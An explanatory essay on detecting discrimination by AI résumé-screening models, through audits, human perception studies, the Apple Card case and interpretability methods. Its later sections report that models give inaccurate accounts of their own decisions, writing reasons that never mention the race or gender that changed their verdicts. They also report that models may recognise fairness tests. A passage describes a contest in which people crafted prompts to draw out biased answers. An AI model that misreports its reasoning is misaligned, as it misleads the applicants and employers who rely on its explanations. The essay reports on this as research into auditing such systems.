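# Discrimination by AI models: what one user can notice and what controlled audits reveal

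## What it means for a model to discriminate, and who can see it

Many employers now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to sort job applications. A screening model is one that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects applicants. Like a human recruiter, it may treat people differently according to race, sex or another legally protected characteristic, and the difference may be only a few percentage points. Some people judge whether this happens from the cases they see themselves. Others run audits, which are structured tests of whether a decision-maker or system treats groups differently.

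Suppose 25 men and 25 women apply for a job as a warehouse supervisor. A screening model recommends 11 of the men (44%) and 8 of the women (32%) for interview and gives a short reason for each decision. The recruiter can read every résumé and every reason, disagree with some of them, and compare the two rates. But the recruiter cannot look up how the model would have judged a rejected woman's résumé with a man's name at the top.

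A researcher studying the same model writes 3,000 résumés and submits each one twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, with everything else unchanged. Each pair is called a paired application, and the experiment is called a correspondence study. The researcher sees both verdicts on every résumé. If 41% of the applications advance under men's names and 38% under women's, the callback gap is 3 percentage points. But the applicants are invented, so the researcher learns nothing about the fifty people who wanted the warehouse job. The researcher may also have given the model different instructions from those the recruiter's firm uses.

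### The verdict that nobody observes

To say that the model discriminated against one of the rejected women is to say that its verdict would have been different had she been a man. This is a counterfactual, a claim about something that did not happen. US law supports this reading. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, forbids employers to refuse to hire anyone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". A practice is also unlawful if race or sex was one of several motivating factors. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) cites a federal appeals court's 1996 definition of employment discrimination as plainly counterfactual.

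Statisticians express the idea with two potential outcomes. For a given applicant, let Y(m) be the verdict under a man's name and Y(w) the verdict under a woman's, with 1 for "advance" and 0 for "reject". The effect of the name on that applicant is Y(w) − Y(m), and a value of −1 means that the applicant would advance under the man's name but be rejected under the woman's. Real hiring produces only one of the two verdicts. *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), a survey of methods by a National Research Council panel of social scientists, treats this as a missing-data problem and illustrates it with Dr. Seuss's children's book *The Sneetches*. In the book, creatures with stars on their bellies enjoy privileges that plain-bellied ones lack, and a machine can add or remove a star. Comparing how others treat the same Sneetch before and after it goes through the machine would show the star's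 effect on that Sneetch. No such machine exists for people, so researchers estimate an average effect instead of an individual one. They assign the characteristic at random, so that the two sets of cases are alike on average in everything else, including whatever nobody thought to measure, and then compare the mean outcomes.

*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) defines discrimination as the effect of perceived race on a decision. Researchers cannot randomly assign a race or sex to a job applicant, but they can change what the reader of a file perceives. In the paper's example, a prosecutor reads a police report and decides whether to bring charges. Discrimination is the average of Y(Black) − Y(white) over the cases that reached the prosecutor, where Y is the charging decision and only the prosecutor's perception of race changes.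 The police may already have discriminated in deciding whom to arrest, but that is a separate decision with its own counterfactual. Applied to hiring, the definition covers only the screening step. Unequal schooling or an earlier employer's prejudice may have shaped the résumé before the model received it, but a test of the model takes the résumé as it stands.

In one respect a screening model is easier to study than a prosecutor. A person who received the same file twice under different names would probably notice, but a model with no stored memory carries nothing over between separate sessions. For names, at least, a researcher can therefore come close to changing one trait while holding everything else fixed.

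### How a screening model reaches a verdict, and why it may change

The operator is a person or organisation that uses a model in its own work and sees only its own cases. In hiring, the operator usually begins with a prompt containing the job requirements, the applicant's résumé and an instruction about the form of the answer. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues built a typical example in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, using real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district. Their prompt contained the requirements from a job posting, the résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers. They asked the model for a prose summary of the person's qualifications, then for ratings from 1 to 5, ending with an overall rating that ran from "definitely do not hire" to "definitely hire". To turn such a rating into a decision, the operator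 still has to choose a cut-off, such as whether 3 or 4 is enough for an interview.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) distinguishes six forms of output: a yes or no, a verdict on an ordered scale, a numerical score, a rubric with a separate assessment of each qualification, a choice between two applicants, and a ranking of a whole list. The form affects what the counterfactual means. In the protocol of *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), the model scores each résumé alone against a rubric for the occupation, and software compares the scores afterwards, so an applicant's score depends on her own file and not on anyone else's. When the model ranks a list, the result also depends on who else is on the list and in what order they appear, so "had she been a man" has to mean "had she been a man among the same competitors,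 in the same place on the page".

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that many organisations use a general-purpose model without adapting it to hiring. These organisations configure the model mostly through the prompt, so for the purposes of an audit, two firms that use the same model with different prompts have different screening systems.

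The same prompt can also produce different verdicts on different occasions. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) attributes this mainly to random sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program then usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early on can lead the model to write a different summary of the applicant and then give a different rating.

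Operators can reduce the randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the program take the highest-scoring token every time, but this does not always make the output repeatable. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the remaining variation to computer arithmetic. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend slightly on the order of the additions, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is processing in the same batch. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the program picks. Hydari and Iqbal add more mundane causes, such as a new version of the model or a change in what the surrounding software puts into the prompt.

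A single swap of names is therefore weak evidence about whether a model discriminates. If a résumé has a 60% chance of advancing under one name and a 55% chance under another, someone who runs it once under each name will see only the first name advance 27% of the time (0.60 × 0.45) and only the second advance 22% of the time (0.40 × 0.55). The two verdicts will agree the other 51% of the time. The model favours the first name, but a single trial points the wrong way almost as often as the right way. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI of its own models, draws the general conclusion that bias in responses is statistical because the responses are partly random. The counterfactual about a screening model is therefore that the applicant's probability of advancing would have been different under another name.

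### Disparate treatment and adverse impact

The recruiter's count, 44% against 32%, and the researcher's callback gap measure different things, and either can be large while the other is zero. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. Adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for one group, whatever its cause. The corresponding legal claim in the United States is "disparate impact", but under Title VII an employer can defend a practice that causes the disparity by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The National Research Council gives the example of a rule against hiring people with an arrest record, which does not mention race but may exclude proportionately more applicants from disadvantaged racial groups while doing little to serve any legitimate interest of the employer.

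Two invented screening models each assess 100 male and 100 female applicants. The first rejects anyone who has been out of work for more than a year and advances everyone else. Twenty of the men and 50 of the women have such a gap. The second scores qualifications out of 100 and advances anyone with at least 60, but takes ten points off any application under a woman's name. The women in its pool are better qualified. Before any deduction, 65 women and 50 men score at least 60, and 50 women and 40 men score at least 70.

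| | Men who advance (of 100) | Women who advance (of 100) | All 200 applications under men's names | All 200 under women's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career-gap rule | 80 | 50 | 130 advance | 130 advance |
| Ten-point deduction | 50 | 50 | 115 advance | 90 advance |

The career-gap rule has a heavy adverse impact but involves no disparate treatment, because changing an applicant's name never changes the verdict. The ten-point deduction is blatant disparate treatment, since fifteen women miss an interview they would have had under a man's name. Yet it leaves the selection rates for men and women identical, so an operator who looked only at the totals would suspect the model with the career-gap rule instead.

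An employer who adopted the career-gap rule to keep women out would be committing disparate treatment under the law, even though swapping names would not reveal it. A name swap would also find no effect, correctly, if the software removed names from applications before the model received them. But as Gaebler, Goel and colleagues point out, an applicant's group might still influence the rating through other details in the file.

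Some scholars think the counterfactual definition is fundamentally mistaken. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to the idea that race is a treatment one could apply to otherwise identical people. On this view, a racial category partly consists of the neighbourhoods, schools and histories that go with it in a particular society, so a comparison that equalises all of those removes much of what it set out to study. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that social scientists and some Supreme Court Justices take disparate treatment to be an outcome that race causes, so the objection also applies to reasoning in the courts.

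In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) replies that one can keep both the richer idea of race and the counterfactual. Write y(g, v) for a decision-maker's response to a person of group g with other traits v. An effect of group is any contrast y(1, v) − y(0, v′), and causal inference doesn't require v and v′ to be the same. Leavitt's example is a correspondence study in France that isolated religion by comparing a Muslim and a Christian applicant who were both of Senegalese origin. The French public debate is about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin, who also differ in many other ways. Comparing those two groups would also be causal, but it would answer a different question.

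The table contains a version of each kind of comparison. Its last two columns vary only the name, while the two before them let qualifications and career histories differ as they do between the men and women in the pool. The all-else-equal comparison is the right one for testing whether a name changes a verdict, regardless of how the philosophical dispute is resolved. The dispute does matter for interpreting a zero in those last two columns, which does not prove that a model puts no group at a disadvantage.

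### Who sees what

An applicant sees one application and one outcome, usually without an explanation or any knowledge of how other applicants fared. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain.

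The operator sees more. It has every application for its own vacancies and the model's stated reasons, and it can calculate selection rates. It also controls the prompt and can resubmit old applications under other names. An operator that does this systematically has moved from observing the model to auditing it.

Vendors, the companies that develop models or sell screening products built on them, may hold records from many customers, which lets them run tests that almost no one else can. Eloundou and colleagues took stored ChatGPT conversations and generated new responses to the opening message as if the user had a different name. They were studying fairness towards the chatbot's users rather than towards job applicants, but their reason for doing so applies to both. Subtle biases can add up across a very large number of people "even if they are undetected by any single user". Because the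 conversations are private, outsiders can copy the method but cannot check the result.

An outside researcher can test any publicly available model on thousands of paired applications and publish the results. But the researcher can't see the operator's real prompt, the real pool of applicants, or what recruiters do with the model's advice. Castleman and colleagues also mention a shortage of large résumé collections for which the correct ranking is known. Without one, a researcher can show that changing a name changed the model's verdict, but will find it harder to show which verdict was right.

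A regulator can demand an employer's records and compare outcomes across groups, but what it looks for depends on the law and the government in power. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional, on the grounds that they press employers to discriminate by race to avoid liability. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review. Title VII has not changed, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, as can plaintiffs under state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). But the EEOC, the federal agency best placed to examine the selection rates of real applicants, now has less reason to do so.

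These people may all say "the model discriminates", but one may mean that a particular woman lost an interview because of her name, another that the model marks women down on average, and another that one firm's process lets fewer women through. Which of these claims can each kind of observation support?

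## What a person can perceive from their own cases

The recruiter with fifty warehouse applications reads them one at a time. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested how well people recognise discrimination in individual cases like these. They usually invent an employer, decide in advance how it treats each group, and show volunteers some of its decisions. Because they know which decisions were unfair, they can count how many of those the volunteers miss and how many fair ones they wrongly suspect.

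### One case at a time

In *Cognitive Biases in the Perception of Discrimination* (1986), Faye Crosby and colleagues reported that people perceived less sex discrimination in a company's pay when they saw the figures case by case than in aggregate. Diana Cordova later ran an experiment that separated noticing a pay gap from explaining it. According to Opotow's *Affirmative Action and Social Justice* (1992), participants could recognise that women earned less in either format, but only those who had the aggregate figures attributed the gap to sex discrimination.

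Discrimination is hard to see in a single case, probably because each case usually has its own explanation. One woman has less experience than a male colleague, and another has changed jobs twice. Each may be a fair reason for lower pay. Someone has to compare the cases to see that shortcomings reduce the women's pay more than the men's.

People can still notice some unfairness. In *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, Rutte and colleagues (1994) showed participants the qualifications and salaries of women and men in ten departments of a hypothetical company that underpaid one sex relative to its qualifications. Participants easily detected the underpayment when the better-qualified sex earned less within a department, but found it harder to detect when the order of the salaries was right and only the size of the difference was wrong.

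Suppose that women in one department average 8 points on a scale of qualifications and earn $58,000, while the men average 7 points and earn $60,000. Anyone can see that something is wrong. In another department, the women average 9 points and earn $62,000, while the men average 6 points and earn $60,000. The women earn more, as they should, but they are still $4,000 short. A reader can work this out only by knowing that the company normally pays $2,000 per point.

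The same applies to the invented screening model with the ten-point deduction for women. With its pass mark of 60, it rejects a woman who earned 68 points and advances a man who earned 61. A recruiter who compared those two scores would notice. But résumés don't come with a score for true merit, and the recruiter can't tell from the rejected woman's file which man to compare her with.

### Seeing only who got through

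A recruiter may look more closely at the shortlist than at the rejections, and outsiders normally see only the people a firm has hired. *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination* (Hsee and Li, 2022) reports ten experiments on how this affects judgement. In one, 448 Americans read about a school whose applicants for teaching posts were 20% women and 80% men, all equally qualified. The principal hired half of them. Some participants learned that 20% of those hired were women, and the others that 20% of those rejected were women.

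These are two descriptions of the same decisions, which treated men and women alike. On a scale where 5 meant no discrimination and higher numbers meant discrimination against women, participants who saw the hires gave an average rating of 5.64. Those who saw the rejections gave an average of 4.53, which means that on average they suspected the principal of discriminating against men.

Hsee and Li attribute the difference to people overlooking the half of the outcome they aren't shown and expecting the half they do see to be evenly split. When the researchers asked a separate sample what the ideal share of women would be, the median answer was 50%, although women made up a fifth of the applicants.

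Poor arithmetic does not explain the effect. In an experiment about dismissals, Hsee and Li rewarded accurate judgements, and the effect persisted among the almost 96% of participants who understood the case and could work out the missing figures when asked. Telling people to think about the case did not help. The effect disappeared only when the researchers asked people to calculate how many members of each group had received the opposite decision.

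People also acted on what they saw. In another experiment, a grader marked essays by Biden supporters and Trump supporters and passed half of each group. Most of the essay writers supported Biden. Among Biden-supporting participants, 11% wanted a different grader for their own essay when they saw who had passed, compared with 51% when they saw who had failed.

People can still notice real discrimination. Hsee and Li also described a company that laid off half its staff, 30% of whom were Southerners. In one version the company kept 17% of the Southerners and 64% of the Northerners, and in another it kept 83% and 36%. Participants could tell the versions apart, and their ratings differed by 2.2 to 2.6 points. But giving the percentages dismissed instead of the percentages kept moved the ratings by 1.2 to 1.5 points. This irrelevant change in presentation had more than half the effect of reversing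 a gap of 48 percentage points. The same distortion would affect how people judge a callback gap of 3 percentage points.

Hsee and Li use two imaginary firms to show how an observer can accuse the wrong one of discrimination. Each firm hires half of its applicants, and the counts below are based on 200 applicants per firm.

| | Women among those hired | Women among those rejected | Women's hiring rate | Men's hiring rate |
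|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 75% | 44% |
| Firm B | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 40% | 60% |

Women who applied to firm A were far more likely than men to be hired, while women who applied to firm B were less likely. But someone who sees only the new employees will probably suspect firm A of discrimination, because it hired fewer women.

The warehouse recruiter is in a better position than most, because 25 men and 25 women applied, and the framing effect disappeared when Hsee and Li tested an evenly split pool. A recruiter who has five women among fifty applicants for a software team will see few women on the shortlist even if the screening model ignores sex.

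### The ability to detect and the readiness to suspect

Two recruiters may disagree about a model because one is better at spotting unfair decisions, or because one is quicker to suspect unfairness in any decision. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study the perception of things like faint tones, separates these two causes. Sensitivity is the ability to tell cases with a signal from cases without one. Response bias is the tendency to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of whether a signal is present.

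In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) used the theory to measure how people detect sex discrimination in decisions about pay rises. Each employee had three performance scores and deserved a rise if their average exceeded 3.5. Participants were not told this rule but learned it by predicting decisions on anonymous cases until they got 18 out of 20 right. They then reviewed 256 close calls, each with a name and a portrait, and flagged the decisions they thought might be biased. The panel said to have made the decisions had made only two kinds of mistake: it had denied a rise to half of the women who deserved one and granted a rise to half of the men who did not.

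The 247 participants in the first study did fairly well. Their average sensitivity was 1.66, where zero would mean guessing, and they leaned slightly towards calling a decision unbiased. Under the theory's standard assumptions, these averages correspond to flagging about 75% of the unjust decisions and 16% of the just ones. Since 192 of the 256 decisions were just, roughly two in five of the flagged decisions would have been just.

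The share of suspicions that are mistaken grows as unjust decisions become rarer. If only 50 decisions in 1,000 were unjust, the same reviewer would flag about 38 of them along with 155 just ones, so four suspicions in five would be mistaken. A recruiter would probably also do worse than these participants, who had practised the correct rule and could see every score it depended on.

Participants flagged denied rises more readily than granted ones, whether or not the employee deserved the rise. The first study found no sign that they judged the denials more accurately. This matters for screening because a model can discriminate by advancing weak men as well as by rejecting strong women. A recruiter reading the shortlist may think a weak candidate got lucky and never suspect that his name helped.

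Participants were also somewhat more likely to suspect bias when the panel had denied a woman or favoured a man. In a second study, with 487 people, the researchers reversed the panel's bias for about half of them, so that it favoured women. The tendency almost disappeared but did not reverse. Participants had learned something from the cases they saw, but they had also started with an expectation about who usually suffers discrimination.

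Women were slightly less accurate than men in both studies, as they had been in a pilot study. Existing theories would, if anything, predict the opposite. Jakob and colleagues suspect that the men and women who volunteer for online experiments differ in other ways.

### When the decision comes from an AI system

Sundar, a Penn State researcher who studies how people respond to AI, says that people often "trust AI to be neutral, even when it isn't". He and his colleagues Chen and Jang ran three online experiments, with 769 participants in total, to test whether people notice a problem in the data a system learns from (*Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, 2025).

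The researchers built twelve versions of a prototype that classified facial expressions, and showed participants examples of its training pictures. In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black, so a system could learn to treat race as a sign of mood. The second included training sets with only white faces. The third compared both kinds of skew with their opposites and with a set in which race and emotion were unrelated. For the third, the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants. In all three, they asked participants whether the system treated all racial groups equally.

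Most participants noticed no bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. They began to notice when they saw the system make mistakes, such as misreading Black people's expressions but not white people's. In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to perceive bias in the training pictures, though often they did so only when the unhappy faces were Black.

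The cue that worked for most people, a visibly wrong label, is largely missing in hiring. Anyone can see that "sad" is the wrong label for a photograph of a smiling woman, but a recruiter can't see in the same way that a résumé was wrongly rejected, because nobody has observed how well the applicant would have done the job.

Recruiters may also come to agree with the model. Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave people hiring recommendations from an AI that favoured candidates of a particular race. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that these people chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, but chose candidates from different groups at equal rates without AI. The participants were not human-resources professionals. Still, anyone who absorbs a model's preference this way is less likely to notice it, because their own choices will match the model's.

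In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people who recruit for US organisations. Most believed that they kept the final say, but many used generative AI to define the qualifications for a job, write the interview rubric or summarise what a candidate had said. A recruiter who checks a model's verdict against a model's summary isn't checking it against independent evidence. The interviews show that the recruiters had less control over their information than they thought, but they can't show how many hiring decisions would have gone differently without AI.

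### Differences that no single user can see

A person who sees only one response has even less to go on. Eloundou and colleagues give an example from a public collection of chatbot conversations. A user asks ChatGPT for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. How often ChatGPT picks each meaning depends on the user's name. Someone who wanted engineering projects and gets nursery activities will probably blame the abbreviation. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference between the names disappeared.

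To find such differences, OpenAI's researchers used 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT subscribers had written between late 2023 and early January 2024, along with prompts from public collections. They replayed only the opening messages, once under a woman's name and once under a man's, because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next. A second language model then compared the two responses, without being told which name went with which response, and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype.

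Chance alone produces many such pairs. If ChatGPT gives everyone education projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, 25% of pairs will match the stereotype (education for her, engineering for him) and another 25% will reverse it. The researchers therefore subtracted the second rate from the first. Here the result is zero, which is correct because the name made no difference.

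For random English prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model tested. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and stayed below 1% for the others. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy or clarity between responses to men and women. Human raters largely agreed with the second model's judgements about gender but less so about race, so the racial results are less certain.

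These rates describe models from 2024 and earlier, but the reason an individual would have missed the differences still applies. At a net rate of 0.1%, stereotypical pairs would outnumber reversed pairs by about one over a thousand prompts, and the user would see only one half of each pair. Eloundou and colleagues also looked for broader patterns, such as simpler language for one group, and say these become detectable only across several thousand conversations.

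### The Apple Card complaint

Sometimes people can compare their result with someone else's, but the comparison misleads them. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter about the Apple Card, a new credit card issued by Goldman Sachs. According to Banking Dive, his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, even though they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. Other customers made similar complaints. Hansson called the outcome discriminatory but did not accuse anyone of intending to discriminate.

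The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks, opened an investigation the same month. It interviewed applicants, read thousands of pages of records and analysed the data behind credit decisions on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers. In March 2021 it reported that it had found no evidence of unlawful disparate treatment or disparate impact, and that women and men with similar credit characteristics had generally received similar outcomes. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021), the bank had based its decisions on factors such as income, debt, credit scores and missed payments.

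A husband and wife often share their finances as well as a household, but they may have different credit histories, which their tax return wouldn't reveal. Comparing their credit applications therefore may not show whether a lender treats men and women differently. Linda Lacewell, who headed New York's Department of Financial Services, pointed out that an authorised user on a spouse's account may wrongly assume that they have the same credit profile as the spouse.

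The department's finding applies only to women and men with similar credit characteristics. If women on average had lower incomes or shorter credit histories, they could still have received lower limits on average, and that difference would not count as discrimination in this comparison. Lacewell said that disparities in access to credit persisted nearly fifty years after Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

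The complaint was still useful because it prompted an investigation that no cardholder could have carried out. The investigation found faults in customer service and transparency. Goldman and Apple also dropped a rule that made approved customers wait six months before appealing their credit terms. Hansson had observed a real difference, but one couple's case could not show that sex was the cause. He was right that customers deserved a better explanation from the bank.

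### What individuals notice, miss and wrongly suspect

People are most likely to notice discrimination that is large, repeatable and visible in a direct comparison. They can also search for it deliberately, as staff and students did in 2023 at Penn State's Bias-a-Thon, a competition to find prompts that led AI tools to give biased responses. *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 75 valid entries from 52 people. The winning entry revealed a bias that an audit testing only for race and sex would miss. Models rated a person with high cheekbones as more employable than one with low cheekbones, as Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* reports.

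Each entry rested on a screenshot of one response, so Guo and colleagues tested 66 of the prompts again on nine models, with 20 runs each. They counted 53 as reproducible, but their standard was lenient. A prompt with two options passed if any model chose the same option at least 15 times out of 20. If all nine models had chosen at random, at least one would have met that standard about 32% of the time. For prompts that asked for free text, one biased response from any model was enough. Curious users are therefore good at suggesting what to test, but their screenshots don't show how often a bias occurs.

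Individuals mostly miss small average differences. With a callback gap of 3 percentage points, the 25 women who applied to the warehouse would together lose less than one interview on average, and the recruiter could not tell who had lost it. Rejected applicants have even less information. In *Perceiving and responding to the Personal/group discrimination discrepancy*, Foster and Matheson discuss why members of minority groups recognise less discrimination against themselves than against their group. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, but someone who sees a single rejection also has less evidence about their own case than about the group's.

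People also miss discrimination that doesn't fit their expectations. *Are the Processes Underlying Discrimination the Same for Women and Men?* reviews research indicating that observers are less likely to recognise discrimination when the victim belongs to a group that rarely suffers it. If a screening model marked men down for nursing jobs, a recruiter might read the rejections without suspecting discrimination.

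The same expectations produce false alarms. In one of Jakob and colleagues' studies, the panel made as many unjust decisions about men as about women. Participants nevertheless rated unjust denials as slightly more frequent for women (3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6) than for men (2.94), and unjust rises as more frequent for men. Observers can also suspect discrimination because the applicant pool is lopsided, because applicants differ in qualifications the observers don't know about, or because the model happens to answer differently the second time. A recruiter who suspects a particular rejection will naturally look at the reason the model gave for it.

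## Whether a model's stated reasons reveal discrimination

Stated reasoning is the explanation a model writes for its decision. It may come after the decision, as a justification, or before it, as a "chain of thought" in which the model works through the case. A chain of thought isn't guaranteed to mention everything that affected the decision, even though it looks like a record of how the model decided and writing it can change the result.

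According to the review *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Turpin and colleagues reordered answer options in a way that nudged models towards one of them. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that option, but their explanations never mentioned the order. Models can also contradict themselves without a nudge. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent argument each time. Someone who read only one of the arguments would have no reason to doubt it, and a recruiter normally reads only one explanation per applicant.

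### The same résumé under two names

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés from information technology and changed only the names and pronouns. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. With short, generic prompts, the gaps in interview rates between demographic groups were close to zero, as earlier studies had found. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might supply: the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and the job's location. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

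Adding Meta's details to the prompt raised the racial gap for the open-weight model Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Gaps across the study reached 12 points and always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

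It isn't clear why the extra context had this effect. A bare prompt may look more like a test, and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found that models can often recognise a fairness test when asked. The prompts with extra context weren't fully realistic either, since they mostly lacked a detailed job description.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in the Meta setting, but the gap returned when the researchers added the top-10% instruction. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of 18 models in a Singaporean hiring context, found that asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and made it worse in some models.

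Karvonen and Marks then searched the written reasons for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o. They found none in the settings where the outcomes were biased. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its verdict on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's name, but its reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of these cases.

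One of these résumés came from an IT specialist with a military background. Claude accepted it under the name Tamika Williams and rejected it under the name Todd Baker. Both responses praised the long experience, engineering degree and record of supervising others, but criticized the résumé's presentation and questioned how well government experience would suit a technology company. The response for Williams concluded that the skills were transferable, while the one for Baker concluded that the lack of experience at a modern technology company might keep him out of the top tier.

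Some of the 63 verdicts may have changed by chance, but chance is a poor explanation for a 10-point gap in one direction. A recruiter who read either response alone would have found nothing wrong with it.

### Changing the model instead of reading its reasons

Karvonen and Marks also intervened inside four open-weight models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran the models on invented decisions about people of different races and genders and averaged the activations for each group. The differences between the averages gave them one direction in the space of activations that tracks race and another that tracks gender.

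During screening, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. If v is an activation, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint along u, the new activation is v − (v·u − b)u. Its component along u is then b for every applicant.

The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The method also worked when the researchers removed the names and signalled race only through membership of a college's alumni group. This is better evidence about the cause than anything in the written reasons, because removing the direction that tracks race shrank the gap. That direction might also track other things, so the result doesn't prove that race alone was responsible.

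The edit had the side effect of lowering scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, it also raised the share of candidates that one model, Gemma 3 12B, accepted from 53.5% to 67%. To make the edit, an operator needs access to the model's internal workings, which companies that sell access to a model over the internet don't normally provide.

### A search for influences that models don't cite

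Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search that can also find influences nobody thought to test. They used it on seven models from 2025 in three tasks: choosing whom to interview (1,336 résumés), approving loans (2,500 synthetic applications) and admitting students to university (1,500 synthetic applications).

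The search begins by generating candidate factors. Software sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity and takes three from each. A language model without access to the tested model's answers reads these thirty applications and proposes details that might sway a decision, such as an applicant's sex, seniority or ability to speak Spanish.

A second language model then writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes or downplays it. For Spanish, one version of a résumé might include "Fluent in Spanish", while the other doesn't mention the language. A third model checks whether anything else important has changed. In the hiring task, this check eliminated 167 of 257 factors. For example, some variants meant to change only a school's prestige had also replaced a bachelor's degree with a lower one.

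The researchers next collect the tested model's decisions on the original applications. They drop any factor that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its responses, because a reader could already see it in the explanations.

The tested model now judges both versions of each application. The informative results are the discordant pairs, where one version succeeds and the other fails. If the factor has no effect, these pairs should split about evenly between the two directions, and a statistical test shows whether the split is too uneven to be likely by chance. Another language model checks whether the stated reasons for the discordant verdicts cite the factor, and the 30% limit applies again. Repeating that an applicant speaks Spanish doesn't count as citing it.

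Testing many factors produces false alarms. In the hiring task, 80 factors remained after the first check of Gemma 3 27B's reasons. At the usual 5% threshold, about four of them would pass by chance even if none had an effect. The researchers therefore divided the 5% by the number of factors, giving a threshold of about 0.06% for each.

To save money, the search starts with 200 applications and doubles the number at each stage. It stops testing a factor early if the evidence of an effect is very strong, or if the factor has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. The threshold for declaring an effect early is strictest at the beginning, because repeated checks make a false positive more likely. Stopping early cut the number of requests to the models by about a third.

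Arcuschin and colleagues checked the method by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants without saying so. The method found 34 of the 40 planted biases and got the direction of each one right. It missed the other six because the checking model mistook ordinary financial language for a mention of the planted factor. When they instructed Gemma to state its bias openly, the method correctly set aside all 40 cases.

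The table shows the gaps in interview rates that the search found in the hiring task for characteristics the models rarely cited. A range means the researchers signalled the same characteristic in several ways, such as by changing a first name or a pronoun.

| Model | Advantage for women (points) | Advantage for Black applicants (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – |
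| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 to 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7 to 3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1 to 3.7 | 3.5 to 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8 to 5.1 | 3.0 to 3.7 |

A dash can mean that the effect was too small to detect or that the model cited the factor too often to qualify, so it doesn't show that the model was neutral. QwQ-32B also favoured Spanish-speaking applicants by 4.0 points, although the job didn't require Spanish.

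Arcuschin and colleagues describe these figures as lower bounds, because their strict thresholds miss small effects. But strict thresholds also tend to exaggerate the effects that pass, since a factor is more likely to pass when chance has inflated its estimate. The existence and direction of the gaps are therefore more certain than their exact size.

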